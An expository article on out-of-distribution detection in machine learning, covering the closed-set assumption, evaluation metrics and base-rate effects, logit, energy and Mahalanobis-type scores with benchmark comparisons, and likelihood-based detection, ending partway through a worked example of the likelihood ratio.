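# Out-of-distribution detection and how large language models change it

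## What out-of-distribution detection is and why reliable systems need it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when an input differs from what a machine learning system was built to handle. A system that recognizes such an input can decline to answer, raise an alarm or hand the case to a person. Statisticians have looked for outliers in data for decades, but the name "out-of-distribution detection" dates only from about 2017, when researchers began to study the problem in neural networks. Early work dealt mostly with classifiers of images, text and speech. The same problem now arises in medical imaging, self-driving cars and chatbots.

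### The closed-set assumption

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its designers train and test it on examples labeled from that list. This assumes that no other classes exist, which researchers call the closed-set assumption. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates it with a model trained on cats and dogs. If that model is shown an airplane, it will return "cat" or "dog" because it has no other labels.

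A neural network first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The last layer turns the embedding into logits, which are raw scores, one for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of −6 and −9 also give 95% for cat, even though both scores are very low. The probabilities for cat and dog always add up to one, which leaves none for "neither".

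A classifier can therefore assign high probabilities to inputs that have nothing to do with its task. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% on average. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the cat-dog model can make the same mistake with an airplane if the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

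People who rely on such a system cannot tell from a label that it is wrong, because it looks exactly like a right one. High test accuracy does not offer much reassurance either, since the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and belong to the same classes.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the data or classes the designers built the system to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or class.

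Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift is a change in what the input is, such as a class that the training data never contained. A covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or sound while the correct labels stay the same. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from driving. Training data from city streets is unlikely to include a kangaroo, so a kangaroo on the road is a semantic shift. A change in the light or the weather is a covariate shift, because the cars are still cars.

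Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat a blurry picture of a dog as an ID input that a good system should label correctly, because it still shows a dog. But which inputs a detector should flag depends on the application. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that a high-risk system such as a medical image classifier may need to reject every input that deviates from its training data, whatever the cause. Valdenegro-Toro uses a strict definition even for pets, and counts a dog breed missing from the training photographs as OOD.

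Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, which makes them much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from those classes. One common test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. For this classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits or surface textures as far-OOD. Some OOD inputs are even closer to the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These images were assumed to be ID, but their real subjects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. For example, a tayra, a relative of the weasel, is labeled "weasel", and a concert tuba is labeled "French horn".

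Anomaly detection is closely related to OOD detection and easy to confuse with it. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and looks for anything that departs from it, through either covariate or semantic shift. For example, a camera on a production line has to spot defective parts, but it does not have to sort the good parts into types. An OOD detector, by contrast, usually works beside a classifier that must still label its known classes correctly. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead separate the tasks by type of shift, assigning covariate shift to anomaly detection and semantic shift to OOD detection. Readers comparing results from different papers therefore have to check which definition each paper uses.

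OOD detection also differs from detecting ordinary mistakes. If a digit classifier reads a badly written 7 as a 1, the label is wrong but the input is still ID.

### A score and a threshold

A typical detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the detector flags an input x when S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise, where S is the score, λ is the threshold and a higher score means a less familiar input. Some methods reverse the scale and flag low scores instead, which is equivalent.

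Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the largest softmax probability, and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This can work even when the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they are lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Their classifier gave random noise a probability of 91%, but most real digits received even higher values.

The usual measure of how well a score separates ID inputs from OOD inputs is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 0.5. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to estimate it by pairing every ID test input with every OOD test input and calculating the share of pairs the score orders correctly, with a tie counting as half. With 100 inputs of each kind,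 there are 10,000 pairs. If the score orders 9,000 of them correctly, the AUROC is 0.90, which is what Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained for digits against noise.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad individual errors. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, one of the easiest contrasts in the field. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network's uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes. A score can also do worse than guessing. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for medical imaging, includes a classifier of surgical instruments. When the classifier labelled an image "grasper", the average probability was 79% for ID images and 94% for images from another surgical dataset. Detectors that relied on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.34 on that dataset, so they tended to rank the unfamiliar images as more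 familiar than the ID ones.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In one comparison, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported an FPR95 of 34.7% for the softmax baseline and 4.3% for the method it introduced.

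The meaning of "false positive" depends on which group counts as positive, so figures computed under the two conventions are not interchangeable. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive and use the same abbreviation for the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

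### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure how many alarms will be correct, which also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are OOD. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95 is 30%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
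| All inputs | 9,435 | 565 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also raises 495 false alarms because it flags 5% of the much larger group of in-distribution inputs. Only 70 of its 565 alarms, or about 12%, are correct.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, state the general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

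Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and π is the base rate of OOD inputs. TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, here 0.70. FPR in this formula is the share of ID inputs that it flags, here 0.05, and is not the same as FPR95. If 10% of inputs were OOD, about 61% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. If only 0.1% were OOD, about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

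A better score would have limited benefit while the threshold accepts only 95% of ID inputs. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because it would still flag 495 ID inputs. Moving the threshold to accept 99.9% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms to about ten, but the detector would miss more of the OOD inputs.

Results from neighbouring fields show how much the base rate can matter. Huang and colleagues used one detector of sudden price moves to look for scheduled economic announcements in three sets of dates. None of its detections were false in the set where every date had an announcement, but 82% were false in the set where about one date in ten had one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are artificial, it calculates, a combination of several detectors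 has a precision of 0.13, against 0.57 for a single detector that raises far fewer false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other. Benchmark tables still lead with AUROC, so readers who want to know how a detector would perform in use have to supply the base rate themselves.

### What a system can do with an alarm

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. The least harmful response is to decline the request. Suppose a bank's dialogue system supports a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or blocking a card. A question about train times matches none of them, which makes it an out-of-scope query. The system can reply that it cannot help, which is much better than blocking the customer's card. If the alarm was false, the customer has to rephrase a question. Valdenegro-Toro gives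 a cruder example, in which a user asks a chatbot for instructions to build a nuclear bomb. It is better for the chatbot to say it does not know how than to recommend putting wood and steel in a blender.

In medicine, the natural response to a flagged case is to ask a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for human attention but instead classifies them with high confidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model without OOD detection will misjudge a disease that was not in its training data and cause a serious misdiagnosis. With the numbers in the table, doctors would read 565 flagged scans to find 70 unfamiliar ones. A hospital might well accept that workload, but the 30 unfamiliar scans that the detector missed are probably the greater worry.

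Cars cannot always wait for an answer, so they also need a safe action to fall back on. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, some robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes request a confirmation check before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then directed the fleet to pull over and park. The episode is relevant whether or not an OOD detector triggered those requests. Unusual inputs often arrive together because one event causes them all, and a team large enough for an average day may be far too small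 for such an event.

Aviation specialists want this monitoring built in from the start. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describe certification guidance for AI in aircraft that requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution.

### Two ways to build a detector

For years, researchers built detectors in much the same way. They collected labelled examples of the known classes, trained a classifier on them and fitted a score to its outputs or embeddings. The detector therefore had to recognise unfamiliar inputs using only what could be learned from the known classes.

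The newer procedure starts with a model that has already learned a great deal about the world through pre-training, a long first round of training on very large and varied data. Users can then take the model as it is or adapt it through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data for a particular task. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so it can compare the two.

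Vision-language models change what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) refers to. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that with CLIP, the vision-language model most common in this research, the in-distribution (ID) classes are the names a user supplies. If the user supplies only "cat" and "dog", an airplane is OOD even if CLIP's pre-training data contains many airplanes.

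Researchers hold four broad views on how to develop out-of-distribution detection. Some would continue to build the detector from the trained model, using its probabilities or the distances between its embeddings. Others would keep the older scores but compute them with language models, which provide richer embeddings and better estimates of how likely a text is. Others go further and argue that pre-trained knowledge can replace the training data, so that a list of class names or a description of the situation is enough. A fourth group would stop asking whether an input is out-of-distribution, a view supported by Li and colleagues' argument that the usual detectors test for something else.

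## The view that a detector should come from the trained model: confidence and distance scores

Some researchers hold that a team running a classifier already has enough to build a detector, namely the trained network and, usually, its training data. Their methods are mostly post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a finished network without retraining it. As Lu and colleagues note, this avoids a slow and expensive round of training. It also leaves the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs unchanged. The simplest scores take almost no extra computation because they use the logits the network already produces.

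The main argument for this approach is that nobody can collect examples of everything a system was not built for. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that OOD inputs are by definition unknown before deployment. A detector that measures how much an input differs from the known data needs neither examples of OOD inputs nor a list of names for them. For example, a camera fault can produce an unusual embedding even if nobody thought to describe camera faults in advance.

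It also makes sense to examine the network that would make the mistake. An airplane is a problem for a cat-dog classifier because of how that network processes it, and the network's logits and embeddings are the most direct evidence of this processing.

Results on large datasets give the view some support. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, including several that change how the network is trained to make detection easier. These changes helped on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, but on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the best results came from post-hoc scores on a network with ordinary training.

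### Scores from the logits

In the formulas below, z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K known classes, and z_max is the largest. For all the scores in this part, a higher value means a more familiar input.

The oldest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline, the maximum softmax probability:

maximum softmax probability = e^(z_max) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

This score depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and its closest rival. Logits of 8, 7 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.73, while logits of 8, 3.5 and 3.5 give 0.98, although the largest logit and its average gap to the other two are the same. An ordinary photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two breeds would therefore get a low score and look unfamiliar, which is one reason some critics say these scores measure the wrong thing.

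ODIN, a method from 2017, modifies the baseline in two ways. It divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax function. T can be as large as 1,000. It also makes a small change to the input, in these steps:

1. Run the input x through the network and find the highest probability at temperature T.
2. Calculate whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease that probability.
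3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases it.
4. Run the altered input through the network and use the new highest probability as the score.

The altered input is x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)), where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The method relies on the change raising the probability more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

A high temperature pushes all the probabilities toward 1/K, but the scores can still rank inputs because only their order matters, and the temperature changes that order. At T = 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. The logits (8, 7, 0) and (8, 3.5, 3.5) then both score about 0.3343, so the dog of uncertain breed no longer gets a lower score than the other input.

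In 2022, Hendrycks and co-authors published an even simpler method that skips the softmax function and uses the maximum logit, z_max, as the score.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses all the logits but does not turn them into probabilities:

energy score = log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Strictly speaking, the energy is the negative of this number. Reversing the sign makes a higher score mean a more familiar input.

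### What the softmax function throws away

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (8, 1, 0) for one input and (3, −4, −5) for another. For (8, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 2,981, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 2,985. The maximum softmax probability is 2,981 / 2,985, or about 0.999, and the energy score is log(2,985), or about 8.0.

For the logits (3, −4, −5), the exponentials are about 20.09, 0.018 and 0.007, and their sum is about 20.11. The maximum softmax probability is again about 0.999, but the energy score is only about 3.0.

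Each logit of the second input is exactly 5 lower than the matching logit of the first, so its exponential is smaller by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This factor cancels in the softmax probability because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator alone, so it falls by 5.

A short identity shows how the three scores are related:

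log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the difference between the maximum logit and the energy score, so it does not change when both rise or fall by the same amount. The two scores are usually close, because the energy score always lies between z_max and z_max + log K. In the example, both are about 8 for one input and about 3 for the other.

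Whether the overall level of the logits is worth keeping has to be tested. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured it for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The largest logit averaged 9.0 for CIFAR-10 images, 7.7 for images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and 5.5 for photographs of textures and of house numbers. In this case, the level helped distinguish OOD images, especially far-OOD ones.

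Ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar inputs get higher logits. The usual training loss is computed from the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit for a given input leaves the loss unchanged. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs of that kind are in the data. But the alignment depends on the level of the logits, which the loss does not fix. If familiar inputs do get higher logits, it is because of how networks tend to learn.

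### Distances between embeddings

Scores based on logits can miss some differences completely. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, represents each picture as an embedding of 2,048 numbers. On ImageNet, its last layer computes 1,000 logits as a linear function of those numbers, so an embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. An image whose embedding differed from those of the training images only in these directions would get ordinary logits.

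Distance scores avoid this problem by using the embedding itself, written h in the formulas. A higher distance score means a less familiar input.

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose in 2018. Setting it up takes one pass through the training data. Engineers compute the average embedding μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that spread:

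Mahalanobis score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose a class has an average of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the horizontal direction and 0.25 in the vertical direction. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average, but their Mahalanobis scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second score is higher because training examples often lie two units to the side of the average but almost never two units above it.

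The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lang and colleagues call this a strong assumption. If a "bus" class contained one cluster of city buses and another of school buses, the class average would fall between them, and an input that resembled neither could get a very low score.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, a 2021 variant, also fits one Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring class, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This removes the part of the distance that isn't specific to any class. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant, first scales every embedding to the same length.

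The nearest-neighbour score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Engineers scale every training embedding to length 1 and store it. The detector does the same to a new input and measures the distance to the k-th closest stored embedding:

nearest-neighbour score = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u = h / ‖h‖

An input in the gap between the two kinds of bus would be far from every stored example, so it would get a high score.

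Nearest-neighbour search requires extra time and memory. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 images and found that it can take orders of magnitude longer than reading off the largest logit. They also warn that storing representations of the training data exposes a system to privacy attacks, which would matter to a hospital that trains on patients' scans.

### Combining logits and embeddings

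ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues published it in 2022. It starts by finding the main directions in which the training embeddings vary. For a new input, it takes the residual r, which is the part of the embedding that lies outside those directions. The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class that stands for "none of these":

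v = α × ‖r‖

ViM score = e^v / (e^v + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The constant α puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. It equals the average maximum logit of the training data divided by the average length of the residual.

Suppose an input has the logits (8, 1, 0). If v is 2, the ViM score is about 0.002, and the input looks familiar. If v is 10, the score is about 0.88, even though the real logits still give a top softmax probability of 0.999.

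ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li introduced in 2021, changes the embedding before another method scores it. Unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations (the individual numbers in an embedding), which can inflate the logits. ReAct caps every activation at a fixed ceiling, for example the value that 90% of activations on the training data stay below. The last layer then computes new logits from the capped embedding, usually for the energy score.

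### How the methods compare

OpenOOD v1.5 is the most convenient place to compare these methods because Zhang and colleagues ran all of them on the same networks and images. Researchers were still using its data splits in late 2026. The table gives AUROC for two of its four benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (with a small ResNet) and ImageNet (with ResNet-50).

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
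|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

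Most of the progress since 2016 is in the table's last column, on far-OOD images for ImageNet, where ReAct reaches 0.94 against 0.85 for the softmax baseline. On near-OOD images, the best method in the table beats the baseline by only about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly had far-OOD datasets in mind when they designed and tested their methods.

The maximum logit and the energy score perform almost identically, as expected from their formulas. Both improve on softmax for far-OOD images on ImageNet but perform about the same as it elsewhere. The plain Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing for near-OOD images on ImageNet, but subtracting the background distance raises its result from 0.55 to 0.77.

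ODIN has fallen furthest from its early reputation. The 2017 paper reported an FPR95 that was a small fraction of the baseline's, but in OpenOOD, ODIN does worse than the baseline in three of the four columns. Zhang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the early tests. Researchers, including those who introduced ODIN, tuned their methods on the same OOD images they later tested on. Some of the images also had visible resizing artifacts, which made them trivial to detect.

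A more recent comparison comes from Liang and colleagues, who introduced a score called LogitGap in 2025. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest, keeps the top N, and averages the gaps between the largest and the rest:

LogitGap = average of (z_max − z_j) over the other N − 1 logits

The method leaves out the lowest logits because they overlap heavily for ID and OOD inputs and mostly add noise. In the basic version, N is 20% of the number of classes. In another version, engineers choose N using at most 100 ID examples and artificial outliers, which they make by blending embeddings and adding noise.

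On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, averaged over six OOD datasets, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 34.9%. The figure was 37.2% for the maximum softmax probability, 38.1% for the Mahalanobis distance, about 48% for both the maximum logit and the energy score, 51.1% for ReAct and 63.8% for ODIN. The maximum softmax probability, the baseline from 2016, thus beat most of the methods meant to replace it. The AUROC values were much closer together, at 0.906 for LogitGap, 0.900 for energy and 0.898 for softmax. By AUROC alone, energy was slightly better than softmax, even though its FPR95 was 11 percentage points higher.

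LogitGap also did better than the softmax and energy scores on CLIP, a vision-language model, but it still accepted about three out of four unfamiliar images. With the ImageNet class names and three OOD datasets, its average FPR95 was 75.2%, compared with 78.8% for the softmax score and 81.6% for energy.

Liang and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing than the results. They argue that the softmax function discards the size of the logits, and illustrate this with the logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have a maximum probability of 0.70. But both also have a LogitGap of about 1.54, just as (8, 1, 0) and (3, −4, −5) from the earlier example both have a LogitGap of 7.5. Like softmax, LogitGap uses only the differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. The energy scores of Liang and colleagues' two examples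 do differ, at 0.92 and 1.34.

They also prove that LogitGap is at least as good as the softmax score when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At such high temperatures, the softmax score depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, so it ranks inputs in almost the same order as LogitGap with all classes included. The theorem therefore covers a range in which the two scores barely differ. The practical gain probably comes from LogitGap depending less on the second-largest logit and ignoring the lowest ones.

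### Why no method wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues found no method that consistently beat the others across their benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour distance has the best near-OOD result for CIFAR-10 in the table and one of the worst for ImageNet, while ReAct shows the opposite pattern. No method is consistently best in newer and larger comparisons either.

Part of the reason is that each score responds to a particular kind of departure. The energy score works when unfamiliar inputs produce low logits, and ViM works when they produce embeddings outside the usual directions. Which of these happens depends on the input. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested 21 post-hoc detectors with EVA02-L, a large and accurate image network, on fifteen sets of OOD images. Seven detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one set. FPR95 also varied far more between sets than between good detectors. The lowest FPR95 was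 1.2% for photographs of plants, 21.2% for textures, and 65.0% for the benchmark's own mislabeled ImageNet photographs.

Performance also depends on the network. On the mislabeled photographs, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 with ResNet-50 and 0.83 with EVA02-L. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight networks in the study. ReAct was much less reliable. With ResNet-50, ReAct's clipping lowered the energy score's AUROC on these photographs from 0.72 to 0.55.

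Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change when they replaced ResNet-50 with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The two best methods on ResNet-50 were ReAct and ASH, a related method that removes most of the activations and simplifies the rest. Both did much worse on transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. The transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76% for ResNet-50, but they were no better overall at OOD detection, probably because researchers had designed most of the scores around networks like ResNet.

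Even two networks with the same design can need different detectors. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by different procedures, and tested 21 detectors on each with eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, then became slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier would also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

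They trace the decline to modern training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These techniques improve accuracy but also compress the embeddings and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Methods that depend on the logits or on a particular pattern of activations declined most, and ReAct was among those that fell sharply. Methods based on distances and other statistics of the embeddings were more stable.

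Other changes to training also help. In OpenOOD, AugMix, which trains the network on a mixture of altered copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 0.78 to 0.82, the highest of any combination tested. A team that wants a better detector may gain as much from changing how it trains its network as from trying another formula.

A more serious limitation is that these scores react to almost any change in the input, including changes that should not matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests with blurred, noisy and artistic versions of the known classes added to the ID images. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points because the detectors tended to treat covariate shift as semantic shift. This might be acceptable in a medical system that should reject every unusual image, but it would cause many false alarms in a car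 driving in fog.

Results from images also may not carry over to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested post-hoc detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, where the output is a number instead of a class. No detector had an average AUROC above 0.55 with any network design, while detectors commonly exceed 0.85 on image benchmarks.

These findings weaken the claim that a detector built from the trained model requires no guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The maximum softmax probability comes close to needing none, since it has no settings to adjust. But ODIN needs a temperature and a step size, nearest-neighbour search needs a value for k, and ReAct needs a ceiling. According to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), papers that use OpenOOD choose such settings on a separate set of OOD images supplied by the benchmark. For ImageNet, these images come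 from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. This is fairer than tuning on the test images themselves, as the early papers did, but it still gives the detector a sample of unfamiliar inputs. A hospital or a carmaker has no such sample of the inputs it will encounter in future, and there is no general theoretical guarantee that settings chosen for one kind of OOD input will work for another.

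## What must be assumed about unfamiliar inputs: likelihood, outlier training and learnability

A classifier learns to tell the known classes apart, so its scores don't directly measure how common an input is in the training data. In 1994, the computer scientist Christopher Bishop proposed measuring this with a second model, which learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no labels. Engineers train this model on ID data, and the detector flags any input to which the model gives a low probability density (probability per unit of space). Researchers also call this density the input's likelihood.

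Modern versions use neural networks. An autoregressive model, for example, goes through an image one pixel value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood of the whole image is the sum of the logs of these predictions:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_D₋₁)

### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and got the opposite of what they expected. They trained Glow, a model that can compute the exact density of an image, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Glow needed 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for SVHN images, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the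 average gap was about 3,300 bits per image.

Two other kinds of density model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per value. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) later reported an AUROC of 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with an autoregressive model, far worse than guessing.

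Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. SVHN images have roughly the same average values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where density is high. Moving the pixels of any image closer to mid-grey raised its likelihood, which supports this explanation.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue that this is not paradoxical. Suppose each input is a single number, and ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. OOD inputs follow N(0, 0.01), so they cluster tightly around 0. Even a perfect model of the ID data then gives OOD inputs a higher average log-likelihood (−0.92) than ID inputs (−1.42).

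Density is an even poorer guide to where samples lie when there are many dimensions. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, each with variance 1, has its highest density at the center, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, which is roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. An input at the center would be unlike any training example, but a detector that flags low density would never flag it.

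Zhang and Wischik still consider low density a reasonable test for outliers, which can be rare members of the ID data. But they treat OOD detection as a comparison between two distributions, and a density model describes only one of them.

### The likelihood ratio

The comparison has a known best solution. Suppose every input x comes either from the ID distribution, p_in, or from some other distribution, p_out. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, concerns all the rules that flag no more than a given share of ID inputs. Among them, the rule that catches the most OOD inputs is to flag x when the likelihood ratio is high:

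p_out(x) / p_in(x) > λ

The proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs that this rule flags, and let B be the set that some other rule flags without raising more false alarms. The difference p_out(x) − λ × p_in(x) is positive for every input in A and for no input outside it. Its total over A is therefore at least as large as its total over B:

P_out(A) − λ × P_in(A) ≥ P_out(B) − λ × P_in(B)

Here P_out(A) is the share of OOD inputs that fall in A, and P_in(A) is the share of ID inputs that do. Moving terms across gives:

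P_out(A) − P_out(B) ≥ λ × (P_in(A) − P_in(B))

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because B raises no more false alarms than A. So A catches at least as many OOD inputs as B. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

Bayes' theorem leads to the same score. If π is the base rate of OOD inputs and R is the likelihood ratio, then:

probability that x is OOD = π × R / (π × R + 1 − π)

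This probability rises with R at any base rate, so a change in the base rate moves the best threshold but does not change the order in which the detector should rank inputs.

A detector that uses p_in alone in effect assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. If p_out has the same value c everywhere, the ratio is c / p_in(x), which is high exactly when p_in(x) is low, so by the lemma flagging low density is the best rule. For images, an even spread means random pixel values, which look like static. House numbers look nothing like static, so it is not surprising that the rule fails on them.

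Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale. Replacing every brightness value with its logarithm changes all the densities, and may reverse which of two images has the higher one. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio avoids this problem, because the change multiplies both densities in the ratio by the same factor.

### A one-dimensional example

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ID inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1). The two bell curves have the same shape, but the OOD curve lies two units to the right. Dividing one density by the other gives:

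p_out(x) / p_in(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio equals 1 at x = 1, favors ID to the left of that point and favors OOD to the right.

| x | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
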